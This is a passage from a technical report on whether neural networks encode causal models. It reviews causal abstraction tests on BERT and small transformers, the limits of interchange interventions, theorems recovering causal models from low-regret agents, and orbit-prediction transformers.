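If the swap gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location of z, the causal model is a constructive abstraction of the network. This means that each variable has its own non-overlapping block of activations, and setting a variable in the causal model has the same result as setting its block in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the definition requires blocks because two models can agree exactly under matching interventions even when it is unclear where in the network each variable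 sits.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to BERT, a language model from 2018, after training it further to judge how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped program produced the correct labels by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, then whole sentences. BERT got 88.5% of the hardest test questions right, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older kind of network. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT had learned something like the tree-shaped program.

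For each inner node of the tree, the researchers looked for a location in BERT that held the relation between the two matching phrases. They took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had labelled correctly and used every ordered combination as base and source, making a million swaps per location. They didn't expect a perfect match, so they measured the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the label predicted by the tree. BERT had a substantial set for almost every node, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller. The best location for the relation between the two object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer. Probes found information about that relation at almost every location tested, but the swaps identified only a few.

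The measure is lenient, however, because a set needed only one swap that should change the label. On all the other swaps, a network that ignored the location might also have passed. Geiger and colleagues also tested each node with its own simplified causal model, so the results don't show that BERT runs the whole tree at once. They claim only that it partially realises the tree.

### Variables spread across neurons

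A network can spread a variable across neurons that also carry other information. Suppose the adding network has two neurons, n₁ = 0.8S − 0.6z and n₂ = 0.6S + 0.8z, and that later layers read both. With the same base and source, swapping n₁ alone gives an output of 6.6, and swapping n₂ alone gives 14.4. Neither matches the 12 expected from swapping S, although the network does use S. Swapping the combination 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂, which equals S, gives 12.

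Distributed alignment search, a later method from Geiger and others, finds such combinations by gradient descent. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the swap as

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)R·h_base + D·R·h_source]

Here h is the list of activations, R is an invertible matrix that re-expresses them in new coordinates, and D picks out the coordinates assigned to the variable. The search keeps the network frozen and adjusts R so that the outputs after a swap match the causal model's as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps that give the predicted output.

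The causal model in these tests describes the network's computation. For BERT, it also described the data-generating process in a limited way, because the tree had generated the labels. A network could also store the causal graph of the world as information, just as it might store the number 9, and use it to answer questions.

### A transformer trained on 59,049 causal models

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, looked for a graph of this second kind. They built every SCM of the form

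Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ + Uⱼ

with four variables, V₁ to V₄, where the sum runs over the variables before Vⱼ. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1. Six of them are possible arrows, with 0 meaning no arrow, and four are constants. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 SCMs.

A 12-layer transformer learned to predict the next token in two kinds of string, each starting with a four-letter code for one of the SCMs. Data strings listed up to two interventions and then noisy values of the variables under those interventions. Inference strings listed one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation for each variable. For 1,000 of the SCMs, the training set contained only data strings.

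For example, suppose an SCM has V₂ = V₁ + U₂. If we observe V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1.3, the noise U₂ must be 0.3. Had V₁ been −2, V₂ would have been −1.7. If the SCM had no arrow from V₁ to V₂, V₂ would have stayed at 1.3.

The table gives the average absolute error in the counterfactual averages. The baseline always gives the average answer over all questions.

| SCMs | Transformer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
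| Data and inference strings in training | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| Data strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

The strings recorded numbers to one decimal place, so these errors are well below 0.1, the smallest difference between two possible answers. The network had never seen any answers for the 1,000 SCMs, so it can't have memorised them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it must have learned each SCM's structure from the data strings and combined it with a general method for counterfactual inference.

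That is a reasonable conclusion about what information the network has, but it leaves largely open how the network arrives at its answers. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) proves that for a broad class of SCMs, the correct counterfactual is a transformation of observed values. In the example, one can compute V₂ + w₁₂ × (new V₁ − old V₁) = 1.3 − 3 = −1.7, which requires the weight w₁₂ but no separate step to infer the noise U₂.

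#### Decoding the weights

Butkus and Kriegeskorte next trained linear decoders to predict each weight from the residual stream at the last letter of the code. They fitted the decoders on 57,049 SCMs and tested them on another 1,000. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Weight | Accuracy in layer 3 | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ → V₂ | 40% | 76% |
| V₁ → V₃ | 36% | 67% |
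| V₁ → V₄ | 35% | 65% |
| V₂ → V₃ | 37% | 77% |
| V₂ → V₄ | 34% | 66% |
| V₃ → V₄ | 38% | 69% |
| The four constants | 34–49% | 50–100% |

In layer 9, the accuracies ranged from 98% for the constant of V₁ to 45% for the constant of V₄. The code is arbitrary, so the network must have learned this information about each SCM during training.

The decoded graphs are much less accurate than the network's answers, though. If the errors for different weights were independent, using the best layer for each arrow would get all six right for only about 12% of the SCMs, compared with 0.1% from guessing. A network whose answers are almost perfect must hold the weights more accurately than this decoding suggests. It may store them in a form that a linear decoder misses, or assemble some of them only after it has read the question. The longer version of the study also uses nonlinear probes, according to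 a summary by Butkus (2025).

#### Overwriting a weight

Finally, Butkus and Kriegeskorte used gradient descent to adjust the activations in layer 3 until the decoder's output for the weight of the arrow from V₁ to V₂ changed from 0 to 1. They then ran the rest of the network, and its predicted averages matched those implied by the altered SCM.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a network trained only to predict can encode a causal graph and use it. The decoder was fitted to the weights, not to the network's answers, so the fitting did not force the answers to be right. The illustrated demonstration covers a single question about one SCM, although Butkus says the longer version contains more quantitative results. It's also a little surprising that the change worked in layer 3, where the decoder for this weight was right only 40% of the time. Later layers may still have used the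 decoder's direction.

The experimental setup also made the task much easier. The variables had names, each SCM had its own label, and the training strings reported the results of interventions. They also contained correct counterfactual answers for 58,049 SCMs, so the network had many examples of the reasoning it had to learn. Most importantly, arrows always ran from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, so the network never had to infer their direction, which is the hard part of causal discovery. With the order known and no hidden causes, even purely observational data would have been enough to determine the weights, by regressing each variable on those before it.

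Butkus and Kriegeskorte present the result as evidence against Pearl's claim that a network trained on prediction can learn only associations. As Butkus says, it is an open question whether the same thing happens in a language model trained on ordinary text.

An overseer would also have difficulty getting the data to train such decoders. Butkus and Kriegeskorte needed the true weights of tens of thousands of SCMs, which they had because they wrote the SCMs themselves.

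### A belief about a common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke removed some of this help. They trained their networks without interventional data, on text made up of triplets of symbols. Each triplet came from one of three contexts, each with its own alphabet and three variables that could be + or −. One variable, the parent, was set by a fair coin flip. The other two, its children, each matched the parent with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The three symbols appeared in random order, so their order carried no information about cause and effect.

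When the parent came last, the network had to infer it from the children. With a matching probability of 0.8, if one child is +, the parent is + with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A second + child multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. If the children disagree, the odds return to even.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters. Each network had one context in which it was never trained to predict the parent after seeing both children. The networks still identified which variable came next in these cases and gave roughly the right probabilities, although their error was about ten times as large as elsewhere. Their predictions were also consistent with the independences in the graph. Once the parent was visible, flipping one child's value hardly affected the prediction for the other.

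The networks were small enough for the researchers to work out how they did this:

1. The vector for each symbol has one part for its variable and another for its value. The value parts of a context's symbols lie roughly along a shared direction.
2. Attention averages the vectors of the symbols seen so far. Two children with the same value give a vector that points towards that value, and two that disagree cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke call this direction the belief coordinate.
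3. The belief coordinate is about as large after one + as after two. But the rest of the vector shrinks when attention averages two different variables, and the final layer divides by the vector's overall size. The same belief therefore has more effect on the output after two symbols than after one.

In the untrained cases the vector shrank only 67% as much, so the networks were less confident than they should have been. Only one of each network's two attention layers was useful, and its pattern depended only on position, so reading a graph from the attention weights, as the Othello and chess study did, could not have identified which symbol was the parent.

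The intervention added different amounts to the belief coordinate after the network had seen one child. If this coordinate really represents the parent, then two predictions have to change together. Let q be the predicted probability that the parent is +. With a matching probability of 0.8, the probability that the other child is + should be

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

Increasing q to 0.9 should thus raise the prediction for the other child to 0.74. The two predictions stayed close to this relation across the range of interventions, most closely in the context with the strongest dependence. If the representations of the parent and the other child were unrelated, there would be no reason for them to move together in this way.

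This is good evidence that the network uses a single belief about the parent, but it isn't evidence of causal direction. This fork is Markov equivalent to a chain that runs from one child through the parent to the other, so the same network would predict equally well if the chain were true. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that their set-up can't recover the parent's precise causal role.

The intervention also changed the network's representation of the parent, which is different from intervening on the parent, just as finding the sprinkler off is different from switching it off. In every case the experiment includes, both kinds of change should lead to the same predictions, so the experiment tests only a model of associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's networks had to distinguish the two because their strings marked observations and interventions with different tokens.

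### Graphs that a language model picks up from its prompt

Both experiments trained small networks from scratch, whereas Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model with about 8 billion parameters. They arranged 16 unrelated nouns in either a 4 × 4 grid or a ring and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words. After enough steps, the model predicts neighbours of the current word. Some researchers think it infers the layout, while others think it only copies transitions from earlier in the prompt. The grid and ring are graphs of which words can follow which, not causal graphs, but the dispute is similar.

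They ran the model on a grid prompt and a ring prompt that ended with the same word, then copied the activations at the final word from the grid run into the ring run. A score of 0 means the model favoured ring neighbours as before, and 1 means it favoured grid neighbours as strongly as in the grid run. The score was 0.60 when they copied layer 16, 0.86 for layer 26 and 0.99 for layer 30.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems because layer 30 is almost the end of the network. Copying the last layer would give a score of 1 whatever its activations represented, since they alone determine the next word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that copying late layers favoured grid neighbours whose link to the current word had never appeared in the ring prompt, which they take as evidence against simple copying. But the grid prompt was 1,400 tokens long and the grid has only 24 links,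 so those links had very probably appeared there, and the copied activations could have contained a transition memorised from that prompt.

Their steering experiment is more informative because it changes much less. They averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over 1,000 prompts of each kind and added five times this vector to new ring prompts. This moved the score to 0.449, compared with 0.019 for a random vector of the same length and −0.006 for one computed after shuffling the labels. Subtracting the vector moved the score the other way, to −0.192. So the model has a direction that distinguishes the two layouts and affects its predictions. However, the same vector had little effect on predictions of individual links that the prompt hadn't shown, and predicting those links is what one would most want from a model of the layout.

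The evidence from the geometry of the activations is mixed. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that when a prompt mixes the two walks, both layouts are visible at once in separate directions. But their measure of the distance between neighbouring words in the activations, which should fall as the model learns the layout, rose from 0.785 for short ring prompts to 0.828 for long ones. They conclude that the model probably combines copying with some representation of the overall structure. That seems possible, but these results don't rule out a sophisticated form of copying.

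### How an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

A more basic objection is that interchange interventions may succeed too easily. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map to find the variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map from activations to variables to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for the kind of swap used in practice.

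The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network has enough neurons in each layer to match the algorithm's variables. It relies mainly on two further assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input. And for each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activations that leads to it.

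Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can then carry out the whole algorithm itself. It recovers the whole input from the activations and calculates the algorithm's variables from that, so the variables only appear to have been found in the network. After a swap, the map calculates the output the algorithm would give and converts it into activations that make the network produce that output, so the test succeeds even though the algorithm was in the map.

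Such maps can be learned. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was fully trained.

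In another experiment, small networks judged whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, either both equal or both unequal. Where the networks seemed to store the two comparisons depended on the map used. Accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer with a linear map but not with a nonlinear one. The most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy even on random networks.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. As Sutter and colleagues point out, it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. But their random language models still passed when tested on examples not used to learn the map, so holding back examples of the same kind is not enough protection.

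### Several causal models for one network

Even with simple maps, more than one causal model can fit the same network. For example, a network that adds three numbers might carry x, y and z separately to its last layer and add them all there, without first computing x + y or y + z. Replacing its activations for x and y with those from another input changes the output just as replacing the sum x + y would, so the network passes the test for (x + y) + z. It also passes the test for x + (y + z), because the same is true of y and z.

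*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found this kind of ambiguity throughout its experiments. Different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the interchange test on the same network, and one algorithm could pass in several places. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the alignment between a given network and causal model is not unique.

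How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the model is used for. The two models of the adding network make the same predictions about every input, and each is right about the swaps it describes. They conflict only if they are read as lists of the steps the network performs, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses whether an explanation has to be unique. An overseer could use either to predict the sum. The ambiguity is more serious when the competing models differ on something the overseer wants to know, as the fork and the chain do on what happens if someone changes one of the children.

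### Activations that never occur naturally

A swap can also produce a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself. Suppose the natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including a version of distributed alignment search, shifted activations away from the network's natural ones.

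Some of these shifts are harmless, because later layers ignore the direction in which the activations have moved. Others make the network respond through a route it never normally uses. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with three hidden units, in which the network assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

from four activations. Natural inputs from class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those from class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is zero for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers A, as the researcher would have hoped. But the only active unit is the third, with a value of 0.5, and no natural input ever activates it. The experiment appears to confirm a hypothesis about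 how the network recognises class A, and it has really found something else.

Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a penalty that keeps the altered activations close to the average of natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model with about 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In simulations, maps trained with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller shift reduces the risk of hidden routes but doesn't remove it.

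This problem is hard to avoid with causal questions. The gardener in the lawn example never runs the sprinkler in the rain, so a network trained on records of that garden has never represented a rainy day with the sprinkler on. Asking what would happen if someone switched the sprinkler on in the rain requires that combination, and there are no natural activations to compare with. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's intervention is safer in this respect because changing one weight turns one SCM into another of the 59,049, most of which appeared in training. Their gradient steps could still have produced unusual activations.

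### Restrictions that make the test informative

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. A linear map such as a rotation can pick out directions in the activations, but it can't carry out an algorithm or look up answers. This would explain why linear maps did poorly on Sutter and colleagues' untrained language models. Allowing only linear maps, however, assumes that networks store variables linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map may miss it, and a map flexible enough to find it may also find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to choose the right amount of flexibility.

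*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that the linearity assumption fails in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, whose representations are clearly nonlinear. It adds that nobody at the time knew of a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Requiring a linear map isn't sufficient either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and experiments, that some linear maps can link unrelated features so that they imitate the hypothesised variable. In one case, the map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

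Other safeguards concern how the researcher fits and checks the map. Distributed alignment search trains the map on the same kind of result that it later counts as a success, so a flexible map could succeed even if the network doesn't contain the causal model. Butkus and Kriegeskorte avoided this problem by fitting their decoders without the network's answers. Running the procedure on an untrained network shows how much of the success comes from the map. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used random and shuffled vectors as a similar check on steering.

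Working out what rival hypotheses predict also helps. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) changes one of several beliefs in a transformer's residual stream, using an edit designed to leave the others alone. It then compares the output with exact calculations for three cases: the edit changes nothing, only the chosen belief, or all the beliefs. An intervention that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to match the second calculation closely.

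A map that creates its variable rather than finding it in the network should also work poorly on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to build the predictor. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. The most reliable predictors were features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour. This suggests that suitably restricted interventions find something real about how a network works. Whether they also find a causal graph of the world depends on the variables in the hypothesis, and for the language models in these studies, nobody had proposed such a graph to test.

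## Extracting a causal model from an agent's behaviour

Richens and Everitt recover a causal model from the decisions of an agent that keeps choosing well when its environment changes. This model can include variables that the agent never observes. Unlike interventions on activations, their method doesn't require access to a network's internals or a hypothesis about what its activations represent.

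### What the theorems assume

The agent makes a single decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on some variables in the environment. Its regret is the gap between the best expected payoff available and the expected payoff of its own choice. The researcher knows the payoff function and has a list of the variables, but doesn't know the arrows between them or the probabilities. The list must include every common cause of the variables on it, although the agent may see only a few of the listed variables.

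The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value. Examples include setting a variable to a constant and swapping yes and no. The researcher can therefore state the rule without knowing the graph. A mixture of local interventions is a random choice among several, with stated probabilities.

Richens and Everitt make three main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the payoff. Someone who forecasts a river's level meets this condition, and someone who operates a dam does not.
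- The best policy depends on the environment. If one decision were always best, the agent could make it without learning anything.
- The agent has low regret after every mixture of local interventions, and it knows which mixture applies.

By Theorem 1, if an agent has zero regret, then for almost all decision problems of this kind its choices determine the graph and joint distribution of all the variables that affect the payoff, directly or indirectly. The exceptions require finely balanced parameters, which have zero probability if the parameters are drawn at random. For example, one variable might affect only the spread of another, when the expected payoff depends only on that other variable's average. The agent would then never need to know about the first variable, and its choices would not reveal it.

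### Finding where a guess flips

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a river is high (Y = 1) or low (Y = 0), and 0 for a wrong guess. A dam upstream either releases water (X = 1) or stays shut (X = 0). A researcher wants to know how likely the river is to be high, but can only observe the agent's guesses.

Each question describes a mixture. With probability q the river follows its natural course, and with probability 1 − q engineers divert the water and keep the river low, which is do(Y = 0). The river is then high with probability q × P(Y = 1). When q is 0, the agent should guess "low". As q increases, it should switch to "high" once the river is more likely to be high than low, so at the flip

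P(Y = 1) = 0.5 / q

If the guess flips at q = 0.625, the probability is 0.8. The researcher then repeats the questions for a river whose dam stays shut and for one whose dam stays open.

| Dam | Guess flips at q = | Chance that the river is high |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Shut, do(X = 0) | 0.833 | 0.6 |
| Open, do(X = 1) | 0.556 | 0.9 |

Shutting the dam changes the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, so X affects Y. If instead the operators responded to the river and their releases had no effect on it, the flip would have stayed at 0.625.

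The guesses also reveal how often the dam releases water, although none of them was about the dam. If it does so on a fraction r of days, then 0.9r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.8, which gives r = 2/3. The researcher now has the whole causal model. (If the river were usually low, the natural guess would already be "low", and the researcher would mix in do(Y = 1) instead.)

The general proof repeats this calculation, starting with the variables that affect the payoff directly, then moving to their parents, then to the parents of those. At each step the researcher fixes all the variables outside the path of interest, finds a flip point and solves an equation with one unknown, like the one for r. To find a variable's parents, the researcher changes the other variables one at a time and notes which changes alter the answer.

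Richens and Everitt's algorithm estimates a flip point by querying the agent at random values of q and counting how often it gives each answer. For the flip at 0.625, a thousand queries would usually give an estimate within 0.03. If the agent never made a mistake, the researcher could instead halve the remaining range with each query and get within 0.01 in seven queries.

### What regret does to the recovered graph

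Real agents make mistakes, and Theorem 2 covers agents whose regret is at most δ. When δ is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows linearly with δ.

In the river example, an agent with regret of at most δ can make the wrong guess whenever the expected payoffs of the two guesses differ by δ or less. An observed flip at q therefore shows only that the true probability lies between (1 − δ)/(2q) and (1 + δ)/(2q). The table gives these bounds for the first two flip points.

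| Maximum regret | Dam left alone | Dam shut | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | The dam affects the river |
| 0.1 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.54 to 0.66 | The dam affects the river |
| 0.2 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.48 to 0.72 | Uncertain |

Richens and Everitt's procedure draws an arrow only if the ranges don't overlap, so the recovered graph contains no false arrows but may omit weak but real ones.

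*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a detailed walkthrough of the proof, argues that Theorem 2 relies on three further conditions that the paper doesn't state. The agent must not randomise its decisions. Its regret must be low in each situation it can observe, not just on average. As q increases, it must switch between decisions in the same order as a perfect agent, at slightly shifted points. The last condition doesn't matter in the river example, because an agent that switched back and forth between "high" and "low" near the flip would still choose "low" for a share of q values within the permitted range. With many possible decisions, the switching could be more complicated, and the error bound would need a further argument.

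Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to make low-regret decisions for any payoff that depends on the model's variables. Richens and Everitt therefore call the agent's policy and the approximate causal model "informationally equivalent", meaning that each can be calculated from the other.

In a test on 1,000 randomly generated environments, the extraction algorithm had to find which of two hidden yes-or-no variables affected the other. Guessing would be right half the time. Each environment had two possible decisions, and with a regret limit of 30% of the difference in their expected payoffs, the algorithm still found the right direction in about 90% of the environments.

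This experiment used a simulated agent, not a trained network. Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision from the true model and had the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret limit. The results show that the extraction tolerates mistakes by the agent, but they are not evidence that training produces agents that meet the assumptions.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

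The first assumption excludes most robots and controllers, since their actions are meant to change the world. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and prove that an agent that adapts well to changes must still have learned the causal model of its environment. They also identify conditions under which one such agent is enough to recover the full model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

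The extraction again uses flip points, but the researcher must know more at the start. According to the workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, the agent must be exactly optimal, and the researcher must already know the part of the graph around the decision. This includes the variables the agent observes, the variables its decision directly affects, the other parents of those affected variables, and all the arrows among them. The researcher must also know the probabilities that govern the affected variables.

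These requirements can leave little to discover. In one of Ceriscioli and Mohan's examples, an AI system controls a sprinkler. The system knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and is rewarded for wet grass but penalised for using the sprinkler. Every variable here belongs to the part of the graph that the researcher must know in advance, so the researcher would start with all the arrows and know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The agent's decisions would add only the probabilities of the months and of rain. A larger environment would leave more to find, but the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

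In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's probability of achieving any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

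Its policy then determines P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Even with δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to fail at most of what it attempts, the bound falls to 0.07 when n is 1,001, so an agent that can achieve very long goals at all must have accurate information about its environment.

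To extract the causal model, an experimenter gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which it pursues. For example, the agent might have to commit to seeing a valve stick either at most 40 times in 100 attempts or more than 40 times. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. Changing the threshold of 40 then locates the probability, much as changing q did for the river.

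Recovering transition probabilities from an agent's policy requires goals that extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the immediate next state while its policy reveals nothing about those probabilities.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This is better evidence about trained agents than the earlier simulation, although real environments have far more than 20 states.

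The recovered model contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It gives the effects of the agent's actions, but it can't determine the arrows between variables that change in the same time step. If rain raises the river within one step, a model with that arrow reversed could have the same transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An overseer would need the stronger 2024 result to predict what would happen if someone other than the agent intervened.

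Their proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses partially observed environments.

### The lookup-table objection

None of these theorems describes what happens inside the agent. A table listing the best guess about the river for every mixture of interventions would have zero regret and the same flip points, but it would not calculate the dam's effect on the river. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, saying their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses one, for instance to plan. In this report's terms, the model is extractable, but the network need not encode it in its activations or use it.

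One reply is that no real network could store such a table. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions, including leaving it alone, so ten variables have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, not counting mixtures of them. A causal model of the same ten variables needs at most 1,023 probabilities. A network that answered correctly for every combination without having seen most of them would have to use some regularity, and the causal model is an obvious candidate.

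This argument makes an internal causal model more plausible, but it isn't part of the theorems, and the regularity might be something other than a causal model. For example, a network might store how each intervention changes the expected payoff and use a shortcut to combine these changes. The argument also assumes that the network answers correctly for all the combinations, which nobody has shown for a network trained on ordinary data.

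The objection doesn't matter if an overseer only wants to know about the river, because a model extracted from a perfect table is as useful for that as one extracted from a perfect reasoner. It does matter if the overseer wants to know what the network bases its answers on, or whether those answers will still be right in untested situations.

### Which agents could meet the assumptions

The theorems require an agent to make good decisions after every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. People usually adapt to much less, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment and has to adjust to one or a few changes without trial and error. Richens and Everitt, who give this example, expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal part of the causal model. In the river example, an agent that was reliable only when engineers diverted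 the water would reveal the 0.8 but nothing about the dam.

Training data also limit what an agent can learn. Observational records of the dam and the river may not determine what happens when someone shuts the dam. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem within the problem of adapting to new conditions. Their theorem therefore implies that an agent that adapts to all these changes must have had interventional data, or assumptions that happened to be right.

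An overseer would also have to tell the agent about each change. In the proofs, the intervention is an input to the policy. With a language model, the overseer could write that there is a 37.5% chance of engineers diverting the river and then ask for a guess. But a wrong answer might come from misreading the sentence or from poor arithmetic, and the extraction would build that error into its causal model of the river. The overseer must also name the variables, so the method can't reveal a cause the overseer has never thought of.

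The extraction depends on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the overseer assumes the agent values all correct guesses equally, but the agent values correctly guessing "high" twice as much as correctly guessing "low", perhaps because its training penalised missed floods. It will switch to "high" when the chance of a high river reaches one third. If the true probability is 0.6, its guess flips at q = 0.556, and the overseer wrongly infers 0.9. If the true probability is 0.8, the overseer infers 1.2 and can tell that something is wrong, because a probability can't exceed 1.

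Checking that the agent has low regret is difficult too, because it requires knowing the best decision after each change, and an overseer who knew that would already have most of the causal model. Richens and colleagues offer a partial solution for their version of the theorem. If an agent acts consistently well according to its own model of the world, the same algorithm recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. An overseer could then learn what the agent believes without first knowing the truth. But the overseer would have to assume that the agent has such a model and acts on it well, because an agent that plans badly might know much more than its behaviour reveals.

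### Networks that predict orbits

A network can predict almost perfectly and still fail when it has to use the same knowledge for another task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions of simulated planets orbiting their suns. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

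Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model would apply Newton's mechanics to a new task. They trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search returned Newton's law every time.

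The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the positions contain little information about that mass, which the force formula needs. A formula search will also return something for any set of inaccurate predictions, so the five formulas are better evidence of error than of five separate laws inside the network. But three of them omit distance, which the network had enough information to work out.

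In their main, broader test, they made up many small tasks whose answers depended only on the true state of the system, trained the network briefly on each, and examined how it filled in the remaining answers. A network that organises its knowledge around the state should give similar answers for similar states, but the orbit model often did not.

Networks trained to predict Othello moves had similar trouble. Vafa and colleagues scored them from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). The transformer scored 0.70 for treating games with the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing games with different boards. A transformer with no training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. The four other kinds of network improved on the first score after learning to predict moves, but all got worse on the second. When one of the other networks had to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong,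 but the board it produced still allowed the right set of legal moves. Learning to predict moves seems to have taught the networks to group boards that allow the same moves, which is all that prediction requires.

These results are consistent with the theorems because the networks don't meet the theorems' assumption of good performance on a wide range of tasks. The results also show that excellent prediction is no reason to think that a network meets this assumption.

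Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the orbit model failed because of how its designers set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the network initially treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, the vectors gave only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86 for each coordinate. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly calculate distances or forces.

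They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable, and used linear probes to look for Kepler's and Newton's kinds of quantity. Kepler described a planet's path as an ellipse, while Newton explained it by a force that acts at each moment.

| Earlier positions the network could use | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
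| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

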